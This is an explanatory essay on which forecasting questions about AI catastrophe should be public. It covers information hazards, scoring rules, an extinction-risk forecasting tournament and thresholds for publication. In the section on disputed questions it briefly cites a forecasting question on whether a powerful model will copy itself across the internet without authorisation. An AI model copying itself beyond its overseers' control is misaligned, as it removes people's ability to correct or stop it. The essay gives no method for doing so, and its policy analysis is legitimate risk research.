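# Which questions about AI catastrophe should not be put to public forecasting

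## What a forecasting question is and what can be made public

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with a deadline and a stated rule for deciding the answer. Websites, exchanges and research institutes put questions about elections, epidemics, wars and the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) to the public or to chosen experts, and turn the replies into a probability meant to guide decisions. A government that puts the probability of a disaster at 5% will prepare differently from one that puts it at 50%. A record of past forecasts also lets anyone check whose forecasts deserve trust.

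Publishing forecasts does no harm for most questions, but for a few, an accurate answer would help people who try to prevent a disaster and might also help someone who wants to cause one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) considered this the toughest of the ten challenges they listed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting contests on threats to human survival. In their view, it becomes serious only if forecasters handle the other challenges well enough to win wide attention, since a forecast that nobody trusts is of little use to an attacker. They thought it would be reckless to sponsor a public contest in which experts rank pathogens by their potential for misuse, but that intelligence agencies might consider holding one in secret if the gain in countermeasures outweighed the risk of a leak.

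This danger is called an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The examples in *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of the large online forecasting platform Metaculus, range from vulnerabilities in computer systems to knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. Metaculus distinguishes information hazards from questions that would reward someone for a harmful act and from forecasts that change the chance of the event they describe.

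### The parts of a forecasting question

Even a simple forecast on a harmless AI question needs a lot of detail. For example, in Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), forecasters estimate whose model will lead Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects.

| Part | Content |
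|---|---|
| Question | Which organisation's AI model will stand first on Humanity's Last Exam on 18 December 2026? |
| Possible answers | Anthropic; Google; OpenAI; xAI; a Chinese organisation; another organisation |
| Background | On 2 February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first, with 38.3% |
| Opening date | 6 February 2026 |
| Deadline for forecasts | 17 December 2026 |
| Source | The online AI dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation |
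| Deciding rule | The organisation in first place on the dashboard at about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 18 December |
| Rule for ties | The model that reached the top score earlier wins |
| Rule for mergers | A successor company counts as the company it replaced |

The last four rows are the resolution criteria, the written rule and sources that settle the answer. Vague criteria can leave the answer in dispute. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made of cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the share of Metaculus questions that end in annulment at about 8%, despite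 professional editing. They estimated about 4% for the 1,499 questions written by their system of AI agents, so a person no longer needs a platform's editors to produce a precise question.

Metaculus asks question writers to apply a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the event happened? "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails the test, because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. The remedy is to replace the vague question with several specific ones.

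Precise wording creates a problem when the subject is dangerous. Forecasters cannot settle a question about an attack unless it states what kind of attack counts, how large it must be and who will confirm it, and the question's author may not want to publish some of that detail.

### How markets, polls and panels produce a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents. A trader who believes the event has a 40% chance of happening expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders therefore have a financial incentive to be accurate. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets for real money. In the United States, the legal term for these contracts is "event contracts."

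Play-money markets work the same way with a currency that exists only on the site. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders bet on which of eight ranges will contain the top score on an index that combines 37 AI benchmarks. The resulting prices implied a 28% chance of a score from 170 to 175 and a 26% chance of one in the range just above it. Eli Lifland has the final say on the result. Traders compete for standing and more play money.

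In a prediction poll, forecasters state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and the organiser scores the forecasts for accuracy and combines them. Metaculus combines them by taking a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In its tournaments, it divides a cash prize among participants according to their performance. Payment need not depend on accuracy, though. In a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011, forecasters on one of the teams received a flat $150 for taking part. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard of the top 20.

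Expert panels draw on a selected group and usually report its median answer. Experts can still be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a test's hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

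### The Brier score

Profit measures success in a market. For polls the usual measure is the Brier score, after a method that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. For a question with a yes or no answer, the common form is

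Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, so its scale runs from 0 to 2.)

Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, about a difficult mathematics test, drew 293 forecasters and resolved "no". A forecaster who said 30% would score (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Had the answer been "yes", the score would have been (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the forecaster believed the chance was 30%, their expected score was 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0% instead would have raised it to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse, and no other forecast would have had a better expected score than 30%.

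Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* contrasts it with a naive rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Under that rule, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.58 for answering honestly and 0.70 for saying 0%.

The Brier score works poorly for questions about catastrophe, because most sensible answers are close to zero. If the disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a tiny difference even though one probability is ten times the other. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome. If the disaster does happen, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity, which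 no later score can offset.

Neither rule can make up for a shortage of events. As Bosse and colleagues point out, each event either happens or does not, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. Rare disasters supply few outcomes, so evidence of a forecaster's skill has to come mostly from other, safer questions. An organiser can ask those questions publicly to find good forecasters before deciding where to put the dangerous ones.

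Whether markets or polls are more accurate depends on how the organiser combines the poll answers. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of poll forecasts. Polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined figure for systematic error. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

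Markets can also forecast well. For the 2024 US presidential election, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports average daily Brier scores of 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based statistical models. Someone who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25. PredictIt, which caps each trader at $850 per contract, did better, at 0.219, and markets without that cap did better still. One election is thin evidence for a general ranking, and the randomised experiment deserves more weight. It suggests that an organiser can get a good probability without offering anyone a payout tied to the event.

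### Five things an organiser can publish or withhold

An organiser may end up with five pieces of information: the question, the probability, the forecasters' reasons, a ranking of scenarios, and the identities of the people who profit. Each carries its own risk, and the organiser can release one without releasing the rest.

Metaculus lets users create private questions and invite up to 19 others to forecast on them. The organiser of a private exercise could still publish one probability for a broad class of events, such as any serious security failure at an AI company within a year, without revealing the exact questions behind it. Metaculus's rule on information hazards also covers private questions, but these skip the normal review, so compliance depends largely on whoever writes the question.

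A platform can make a question public while keeping the probability hidden. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest answers do not sway later ones. A platform could hide a sensitive forecast in the same way until the deadline, or show it only to a public health agency. It could also publish the arguments on each side without a probability.

The reasons for a forecast often reveal more than the number. An attacker learns almost nothing about method from a forecast of 2%, but an explanation of why the chance is 2% and not 20% may identify the obstacle that stops most attempts. Markets produce a price without requiring any trader to explain it, so a probability can be published without reasons. It is less clear how much the public loses when the reasons are left out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg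 and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) had incentives to share their best arguments about threats to humanity. After four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Policymakers with no settled opinion might learn more from the same arguments.

When a question has several possible answers, the forecasts rank them. The forecasts on Humanity's Last Exam rank six groups of AI developers, which is harmless. If the answers were pathogens or buildings, the same format would give readers a ranked list of promising choices for an attack. The organiser can avoid this by keeping the breakdown private and publishing only the probability that at least one of the listed events will occur.

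A market operator must know which account to pay but need not tell the public who owns it. The operator could give the names of those who profit to a regulator and show everyone else only the price. A closed contest could instead publish the names of its best forecasters and keep its questions secret. Identity matters because a well-timed profit may be a sign of inside knowledge or of outcome manipulation, in which a trader changes the event to win the bet.

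### The questions in dispute

These choices become pressing in three subjects, and public questions on or close to all of them already exist. Biological uplift is the added ability to cause biological harm that a person gains from using an AI system. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* includes a question on whether biotechnology would be the cause of a global catastrophe, and Manifold has one on AI and bioweapons plans. A laboratory breach is the theft of secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from an AI company, or another serious failure of its security. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a public list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes one on the chance that a powerful new model will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Attacks on AI infrastructure include strikes on data centres and sabotage of the networks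 that connect them, and Polymarket has listed a contract on undersea cables.

Some people would ask nearly all questions about AI catastrophe publicly, because they think society prepares better when everyone can see and challenge the odds. Others would leave some of these questions unasked, because they think no forecast could justify the help or motive that the question might give an attacker. A third group takes a middle position and favours closed forecasting, in which selected people make the forecasts and the organiser withholds some or all of the questions, answers or reasons from the public.

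## The view that nearly every question should be asked in public

People who favour openness would publish nearly every forecasting question about AI catastrophe, along with the probabilities and, where possible, the forecasters' reasons. They would still withhold technical instructions for causing harm. The economist Robin Hanson took a similar position when he defended the Policy Analysis Market, a US government project cancelled in 2003.

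Supporters accept that publication may do some harm, and they weigh it against the good:

net benefit = fall in the chance of catastrophe from better preparation − rise in that chance from what attackers learn

Suppose a type of disaster has a 2% chance of happening within ten years. If a public forecast prompts preparations that cut the chance by 0.2 percentage points, but also helps attackers enough to raise it by 0.05 points, the chance falls to 1.85% and publishing the forecast is worthwhile. Supporters expect the harm to be small for most questions, because a skilled attacker needs only one method that works and can learn far more from published science than from a probability. People who plan defences have to compare the whole range of risks, so they gain more from open discussion than attackers do.

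### Accountability and the correction of errors

Politicians and company leaders rely on forecasts whenever they argue about AI policy, but they seldom state them. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made this complaint in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said that people at congressional hearings and expert workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly any of them name the probability they start from. Without a shared set of numbers, he said, "it becomes much harder to talk about disagreement". He offered inflation forecasting as a model. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions of prices, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so economists can see how expectations change.

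The same discipline could apply to AI companies. A company that calls the risk of a laboratory breach "low" can never be shown to be wrong. If a public forecast puts the risk at 10% within a year, journalists and regulators can ask the company for its own figure and compare both with a record of what happens. The institute's chief executive, in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* (2026), points out that leaders' forecasts are already influential. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter by 2027", which informs much of the company's policy outreach.

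Public forecasts also let outsiders find mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI systems did far better on a mathematics test than AI experts or superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of this error, while superforecasters kept underestimating the systems. Anyone using the forecasts could then give superforecasters less weight on that subject.

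### Funding priorities and the cost of secrecy

Donors and governments cannot divide money well among dangers if they can see the odds for only some of them. In *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), a biosecurity researcher describes this problem within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Members want to know whether engineered pandemics deserve more effort than AI, but many of them treat even the likelihood of a pandemic that ends humanity as an information hazard.

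The researcher estimates that powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, at $500 each, and would last about five years. A government would want strong reasons before spending that much, and the people asking for the money may feel unable to give those reasons.

The essay also argues that secrecy encourages deference, because junior people copy the conclusions of senior people who cannot explain their reasoning. One biosecurity researcher who read a draft described a "gospel" of a few approved projects that newcomers fixate on while neglecting other promising defences. Much also depended on staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, who had little time to explain their judgements. Outsiders grew suspicious of policy advice that came without reasons. A professor who sympathised with the movement could not see how its members expected "to solve a problem without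 being able to discuss its nature".

This testimony comes from a small community, much of it is anonymous, and it does not measure how many bad decisions secrecy caused. The essay's author does not want everything published, and suggests clearer guidance, a hotline for doubtful cases and a secured online forum. A grant-maker who replied to the essay said that much of the field's silence has ordinary causes, such as lack of time and worries about relations with donors. Public forecasting would not remove these causes.

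A company or ministry could avoid the hazard by buying forecasts privately. Supporters of openness answer that leaders are unlikely to commission a forecast that might discredit a plan their reputations depend on. If an AI company intends to race ahead of less careful rivals, a public forecast that such races usually end badly would reach its staff, investors and critics even if its leaders did not want to hear it. It would also reach people who ask chatbots for advice, since chatbots draw on public information. This argument is strongest when a company's own conduct creates the risk, and weaker for biological attacks, where forecasters can often identify the few officials and scientists able to act and inform them directly.

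### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main test of asking openly about human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on the risks in question. The institute chose the participants from applicants, but it published material from the tournament afterwards, including the questions, the median answers and the main arguments for high and low estimates.

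*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the early stages. Participants forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Later the experts and superforecasters debated each other. Most people spent dozens of hours on the work. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because participants couldn't wait until 2100 to be paid, it also tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

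The results for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the results for AI come from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

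Karger and colleagues suspect that these gaps persisted through months of argument because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and faced little risk of being embarrassed by feedback on questions about the distant future. Some participants blamed the format. They recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, whose notes often seemed hasty.

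Publication drew two useful criticisms that bear directly on how far anyone should trust the 3%. One reader pointed to a survey in the report in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though it probably mattered less for experts and superforecasters, and that a project on forecasting low probabilities had begun. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas.

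The published figures also gave reason to question existing priorities. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, making nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord had judged engineered pathogens about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord was estimating a wider class of disasters over a slightly different period, but those differences hardly explain a reversal of this size. Readers could discuss the disagreement without naming specific pathogens.

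The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by September 2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, and they were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of their forecasts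 improved accuracy considerably.

However, the scoring could not settle the dispute about extinction, because people who did well on the short-range questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of the long-range risks. Since the forecasts were public, everyone could see who was wrong about AI benchmarks, but policymakers still had little reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 3% to one of 0.38%.

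A later project gave 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI more time to find the source of their dispute. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the best short-range question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. But the sceptics were worried too, and gave a 30% chance of an AI disaster, such as extinction or the loss of half of humanity, within 1,000 years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was about timing, which matters to anyone deciding how soon to act.

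### Whether publication has changed a decision

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold doubts that any of this matters. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), the forecaster estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and sees no proof that it has led to better decisions. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, a practitioner similarly reports that even organisations devoted to careful reasoning read forecasts without acting on them.

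The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive disagrees in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*, saying that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to build more capable models and has advised senior US national security officials, but cannot share most of the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most impressive evidence. Even if it is all true, it mainly supports giving advice privately and is weak evidence about the value of publishing forecasts.

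The chief executive's best public example is a call for proposals to build better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The tournament helped inspire the call, which cites it. Forecasters had expected AI systems to outgrow most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of why people disagreed about AI's effects. This was a real funding decision, but it was about how to measure AI, not how to prevent a disaster.

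One commenter on the sceptic's essay had used prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when people should evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and what emergency supplies to keep there. Another pointed out that traders have a reason to bet against the end of the world, because money is useful to them only if the world survives. Prices may therefore understate the risk.

Governments have encouraged forecasters less. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it, according to *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, however, argues that forecasts by skilled generalists could improve government decisions even if those forecasts are only somewhat more accurate than experts' forecasts. Karger accepted in 2024 that there was less evidence for the usefulness of such forecasts than for that of weather forecasts,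 which save lives.

Public forecasts have guided a few modest decisions, but nobody has publicly shown that one changed what a government or an AI company did about a catastrophic risk. This weakens the case for openness, because if publication brings little extra preparation, even slight help to attackers could outweigh that benefit. But attackers may also have little interest in a forecast that officials ignore.

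### Broad probabilities and detailed scenarios

Critics of full openness can accept everything the tournament published, but they object that broad probabilities are safe largely because they leave out the detail that would persuade anyone to act. Karger and colleagues themselves warned that numbers alone "win few hearts and minds". A commenter on the biosecurity essay doubted that any description of a biological threat detailed enough to convince a sceptical donor could be worth the hazard of publishing it.

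Supporters reply that a forecast can include persuasive detail without being dangerous. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years, reached millions of readers. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* credits its success to a vivid, well-researched story about rivalry with China, regulation and the choices of AI companies, and suggests that the same forecast as a bare probability "would fall flat". None of that detail tells anyone how to carry out an attack. Another commenter on the biosecurity essay similarly suggested defending each pandemic policy with the least hazardous argument that will support it. Natural outbreaks are reason enough to stockpile basic masks, and laboratory accidents can justify better respirators. Only a few policies would require discussing deliberate attacks.

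This reply works well for questions about how institutions will behave, but less well for questions about how an attack might succeed. The general idea of an attack may be the hardest part to come up with, so leaving out the technical steps would not make the question safe to publish. Karger and colleagues would prefer to decide which questions should be public through "an open inquiry into how open we should be", but they concede that for bioterrorism even that debate might be too risky to hold in public.

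## The view that some questions should not be asked in public

People who hold the cautious view would put most questions about AI catastrophe to the public. They object to a few because they think the wording or the answer would help an attacker more than it would help anyone else.

### How a question can spread hazardous information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm and distinguished six forms in which it spreads. Four of them matter for forecasting questions.

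| Type | What spreads | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | A specific fact | "Will the code 4719 still open the office safe on 1 June?" |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | "Will any pupil hand in an older sibling's essay this term?" |
| Attention hazard | A pointer to something already public | "Which of the town's eight car parks will issue the fewest fines this year?" |
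| Signalling hazard | A hint about the person who asks | A bakery asks, "Will our flour supplier go bankrupt before Christmas?" |

(The other two are bad examples that people imitate and vivid wording that stirs up harmful states of mind. They matter more for a long published scenario than for a short question.)

Hiding the forecast would not help in the safe and essay examples, because the question itself reveals the code or the trick. In the car park example, most of the harm comes from the forecasts. Every driver knows where the car parks are, but the forecasts rank them by the chance of parking there without paying.

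The bakery's supplier and rivals can infer from its question that it has doubts. Similarly, a government agency that pays for forecasts about one form of attack may reveal where it thinks it is vulnerable. Signalling can also discourage the people an organiser most wants to hear from. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. He also cites a study with evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. Forecasters might become similarly reluctant to dissent if their reasons appear under their own names.

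Attention hazards are the hardest to judge, because everything in the question may already be published. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm and must search for a good one. Bostrom argues that public discussion of a society's greatest weaknesses shortens this search, and that better discussion shortens it more. A forecasting contest could shorten it a great deal, because it gathers well-informed people, rewards good judgement and ranks the results.

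Something similar has happened with biological weapons. Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* cites a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. One email is weak evidence about a whole organisation's motives, and al-Zawahiri was describing repeated public warnings, which draw much more attention than a probability on a website. Still, it suggests that people who intend harm sometimes take ideas from their opponents' worries.

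Suppressing information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Deleting a question after thousands of people have seen it may therefore do more harm than the question did, which is a practical reason to screen questions before they open.

### Why defenders may gain little from a detailed answer

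Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for discussion groups on pandemics. They think the harms of discussing how a biological attack might work will often outweigh the benefits, partly because the benefits are smaller than people expect. Many biological weaknesses are far harder to fix than flaws in software, which programmers can usually repair once they know about them. Knowing which threat is most likely may not change anyone's plans either, because cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly would help against a wide range of diseases.

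This answers part of the argument about funding. Donors who want to know whether pandemics deserve more money than AI need a broad probability for each, not a forecast that compares methods of attack.

Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the harm of early disclosure by imagining an unknown weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it, other people will discover and discuss it in ten years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. Disclosing it today would increase the exposure by half, to 30 years. They conclude that the total risk could rise by 2.5 percentage points, which is right only if the design on its own carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it makes up 5% of the total risk, as their wording suggests, the total grows by one-fortieth, for example from 4% to 4.1%. That is still a serious increase from one careless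 disclosure, but much smaller than the one they state.

They also worry about people who act alone. If 24 people think of a dangerous idea and keep quiet, the 25th can still release it, and nobody can take it back. Suppose each of the 25 has only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding the idea is safe to share. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one shares it is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Forecasting platforms are exposed to this problem because many people can write questions, and an author rejected by one site can try another. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise people to consult someone more experienced before they publish.

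They still list some subjects in biology and AI that seem safe to discuss, including how much language models can explain about well-known biological weapons and the published methods for measuring this. They worry about discussing whether models could come up with new weapons.

### The two camps that Karger and colleagues describe

Karger and colleagues place themselves near the middle of this dispute. They take seriously Bostrom's later argument that technology is advancing faster than humanity's ability to contain its side effects, and they would not run a public contest on pathogens, which they call reckless. In that contest, experts would compete to predict one another's answers, so the organiser could score the entries without waiting for an attack or running an experiment. It would quickly produce a list that reflected the best available judgement.

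They see a laissez-faire camp at one end of the dispute, which dislikes limits on inquiry and treats the matter as a problem of measurement. Its members would estimate the harm from allowing a study that mainly helps attackers and from blocking one that mainly helps defenders, then ask how much risk different people are willing to accept for a given benefit. At the other end they see a dirigiste camp, named after the French word for state direction of an economy, which would veto research whenever a credible authority can describe a plausible way to misuse it.

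Karger and colleagues distrust both the laissez-faire approach, which they expect to let through work whose risks far exceed its benefits, and the dirigiste approach, which they expect to allow no risk at all. Their working rule is to go ahead at full speed unless leading scientists give warning, and then to slow down. In 2022, they thought scientists were giving such a warning about engineered pandemics. They admit they lack expertise in the underlying science.

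They also suggest a way to find out what the camps disagree about. In their example, two factions want the same future for humanity. One thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that destructive technology will outpace defences, and so favours open debate. The other puts that chance at 999 in 1,000 and favours strict control. Each faction would predict what the other expects an elite panel of truth-seeking scientists to conclude. The panel need not exist, because the organiser scores each faction's prediction against what the other faction actually says. Researchers would also record how far each side's probability would have to move before it changed its policy. Here, both would switch at 10 in 1,000. Since the factions share values, they would agree on policy once they agreed on the probability.

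The exercise would require few resources, and it could reveal whether a dispute over secrecy is about facts or values. There is less reason to expect it to end the dispute. Karger and colleagues say the factions should converge "in theory", but months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly moved either side. A faction can also learn to predict its opponents perfectly and still think they are wrong. Karger and colleagues doubt that two groups with such different views of the facts would share values.

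### A threshold for publication

The example of the two factions can be turned into a rule. Let p be the chance that publishing a question helps attackers more than defenders. Let B be the gain if it does not and L the loss if it does, both in the same units, such as lives. Publication is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

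publish when p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, which is the 10 in 1,000 at which both factions switch. Both apply the same rule correctly, but the faction that puts p at 1 in 1,000 expects publication to bring a net gain of 0.999B − 0.099B = 0.9B, while the faction that puts it at 999 in 1,000 expects a net loss of about 98.9B.

The next table shows how the verdict depends on p and L.

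| Size of the loss | Threshold | If p is 0.05% | If p is 0.5% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 9B | 10% | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| L = 99B | 1% | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| L = 999B | 0.1% | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |

Two people who agree that p is 0.5% will still disagree about publication if one thinks the loss would be 99 times the gain and the other thinks it would be 999 times. This can easily happen with questions about extinction, because someone who counts only people alive today will arrive at a much smaller L than someone who also counts the generations that would never be born. That difference is about values, so better forecasting cannot settle it.

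The size of the gain, B, matters just as much, and those who favor caution can point to the lack of public evidence that forecasts have changed major decisions about catastrophic risks. If B is half what supporters of openness assume and L is unchanged, a threshold of 1% falls to about 0.5%.

The rule is hard to apply because its thresholds are so low. Few people can tell a chance of 0.5% from one of 0.05%, and the tournament's survey of the public showed how much the format of an answer can change such estimates. Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. Karger and colleagues discuss Bostrom's thought experiment in which physicists discover an easy way to build an atomic bomb before the Second World War. Publishing the discovery could have let Nazi Germany build a bomb, but it could also have let Poland build one, and Hitler might then have decided not to invade. The war might have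 killed 600 million people instead of 60 million, or it might never have begun. Karger and colleagues would still bet on secrecy, but they use the case to show how quickly an obvious verdict becomes uncertain.

Rough numbers are enough for ordinary questions. A question about which company will lead an AI benchmark has a tiny p and a modest L, so the rule would allow it on any reasonable estimate. A public ranking of pathogens has a substantial p, an enormous L and, if Bakerlee and Alexanian are right about defences, a small B. The rule is least helpful for questions between these extremes, where it mainly helps people identify which number they disagree about.

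### Why a veto on any conceivable harm fails

A stricter version of the cautious view would forbid any question that could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. This sets the rule's threshold at zero, as if the loss were infinite or the gain were zero. It would rule out almost every question, because someone with enough imagination can find a reason to put p above zero for anything. Looters might use a hurricane forecast to learn which town will soon be empty, and thieves might use the benchmark question to learn which company's model is most worth stealing.

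The veto also contradicts itself, because silence can lead to disaster too. *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes a hypothetical case in which scientists discover that a new virus is more dangerous than expected but tell nobody, in case the news inspires an attacker. Laboratories that handle the virus therefore keep their old safety procedures. It also gives a real example from the early 1970s, when a graduate student told other students about a planned genetic experiment. Word reached a scientist outside the laboratory, who warned the student's supervisor of dangers the laboratory had not fully thought through. A strict rule against discussing hazards could have prevented that warning.

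Crawford and colleagues complain that calling "Info hazard!" ends a discussion by fiat, since the person who does so can refuse to explain by saying that the explanation is hazardous too. They fear that the conversation will then move to places where nobody takes care. Bostrom does not support a general veto either. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, and he notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

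A platform can avoid the worst of this by asking anyone who wants to block a question to give rough figures for p, B and L, and by letting a few trusted reviewers see the reasons. It will also need general policies, because the effects of single decisions add up. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that one discussion is unlikely to do significant harm, but they worry about a culture in which thousands of well-meaning people invent ways to attack. Bostrom describes the opposite danger, that norms of honesty and open inquiry may weaken everywhere if people allow themselves convenient exceptions. He suggests this may be the strongest reason for uncompromising openness, and points out that it is itself an argument from an information hazard.

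### The moral objection to betting on deaths

Some critics would reject certain questions because they think it is wrong to bet on mass death, whether or not the bet harms anyone. Two US senators attacked the Policy Analysis Market partly on this ground in 2003.

Sandel (2013), in *The Moral Economy of Speculation*, gives an example of betting that seems wrong even if it does not harm the people bet on. In 1765 about 800 German refugees were on the outskirts of London without food or shelter, abandoned by the people who had brought them to England. Speculators at Lloyd's, the insurance market, bet on how many would die within a week. The gamblers had not caused the refugees' plight, and the refugees presumably neither knew of the bets nor were harmed by them. Most people still find the bets appalling. Sandel thinks this is because they express a dehumanising indifference to suffering, which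 is a mark of bad character in the gambler and coarsens a society that encourages it. In 1774 Parliament banned insurance on the lives of strangers.

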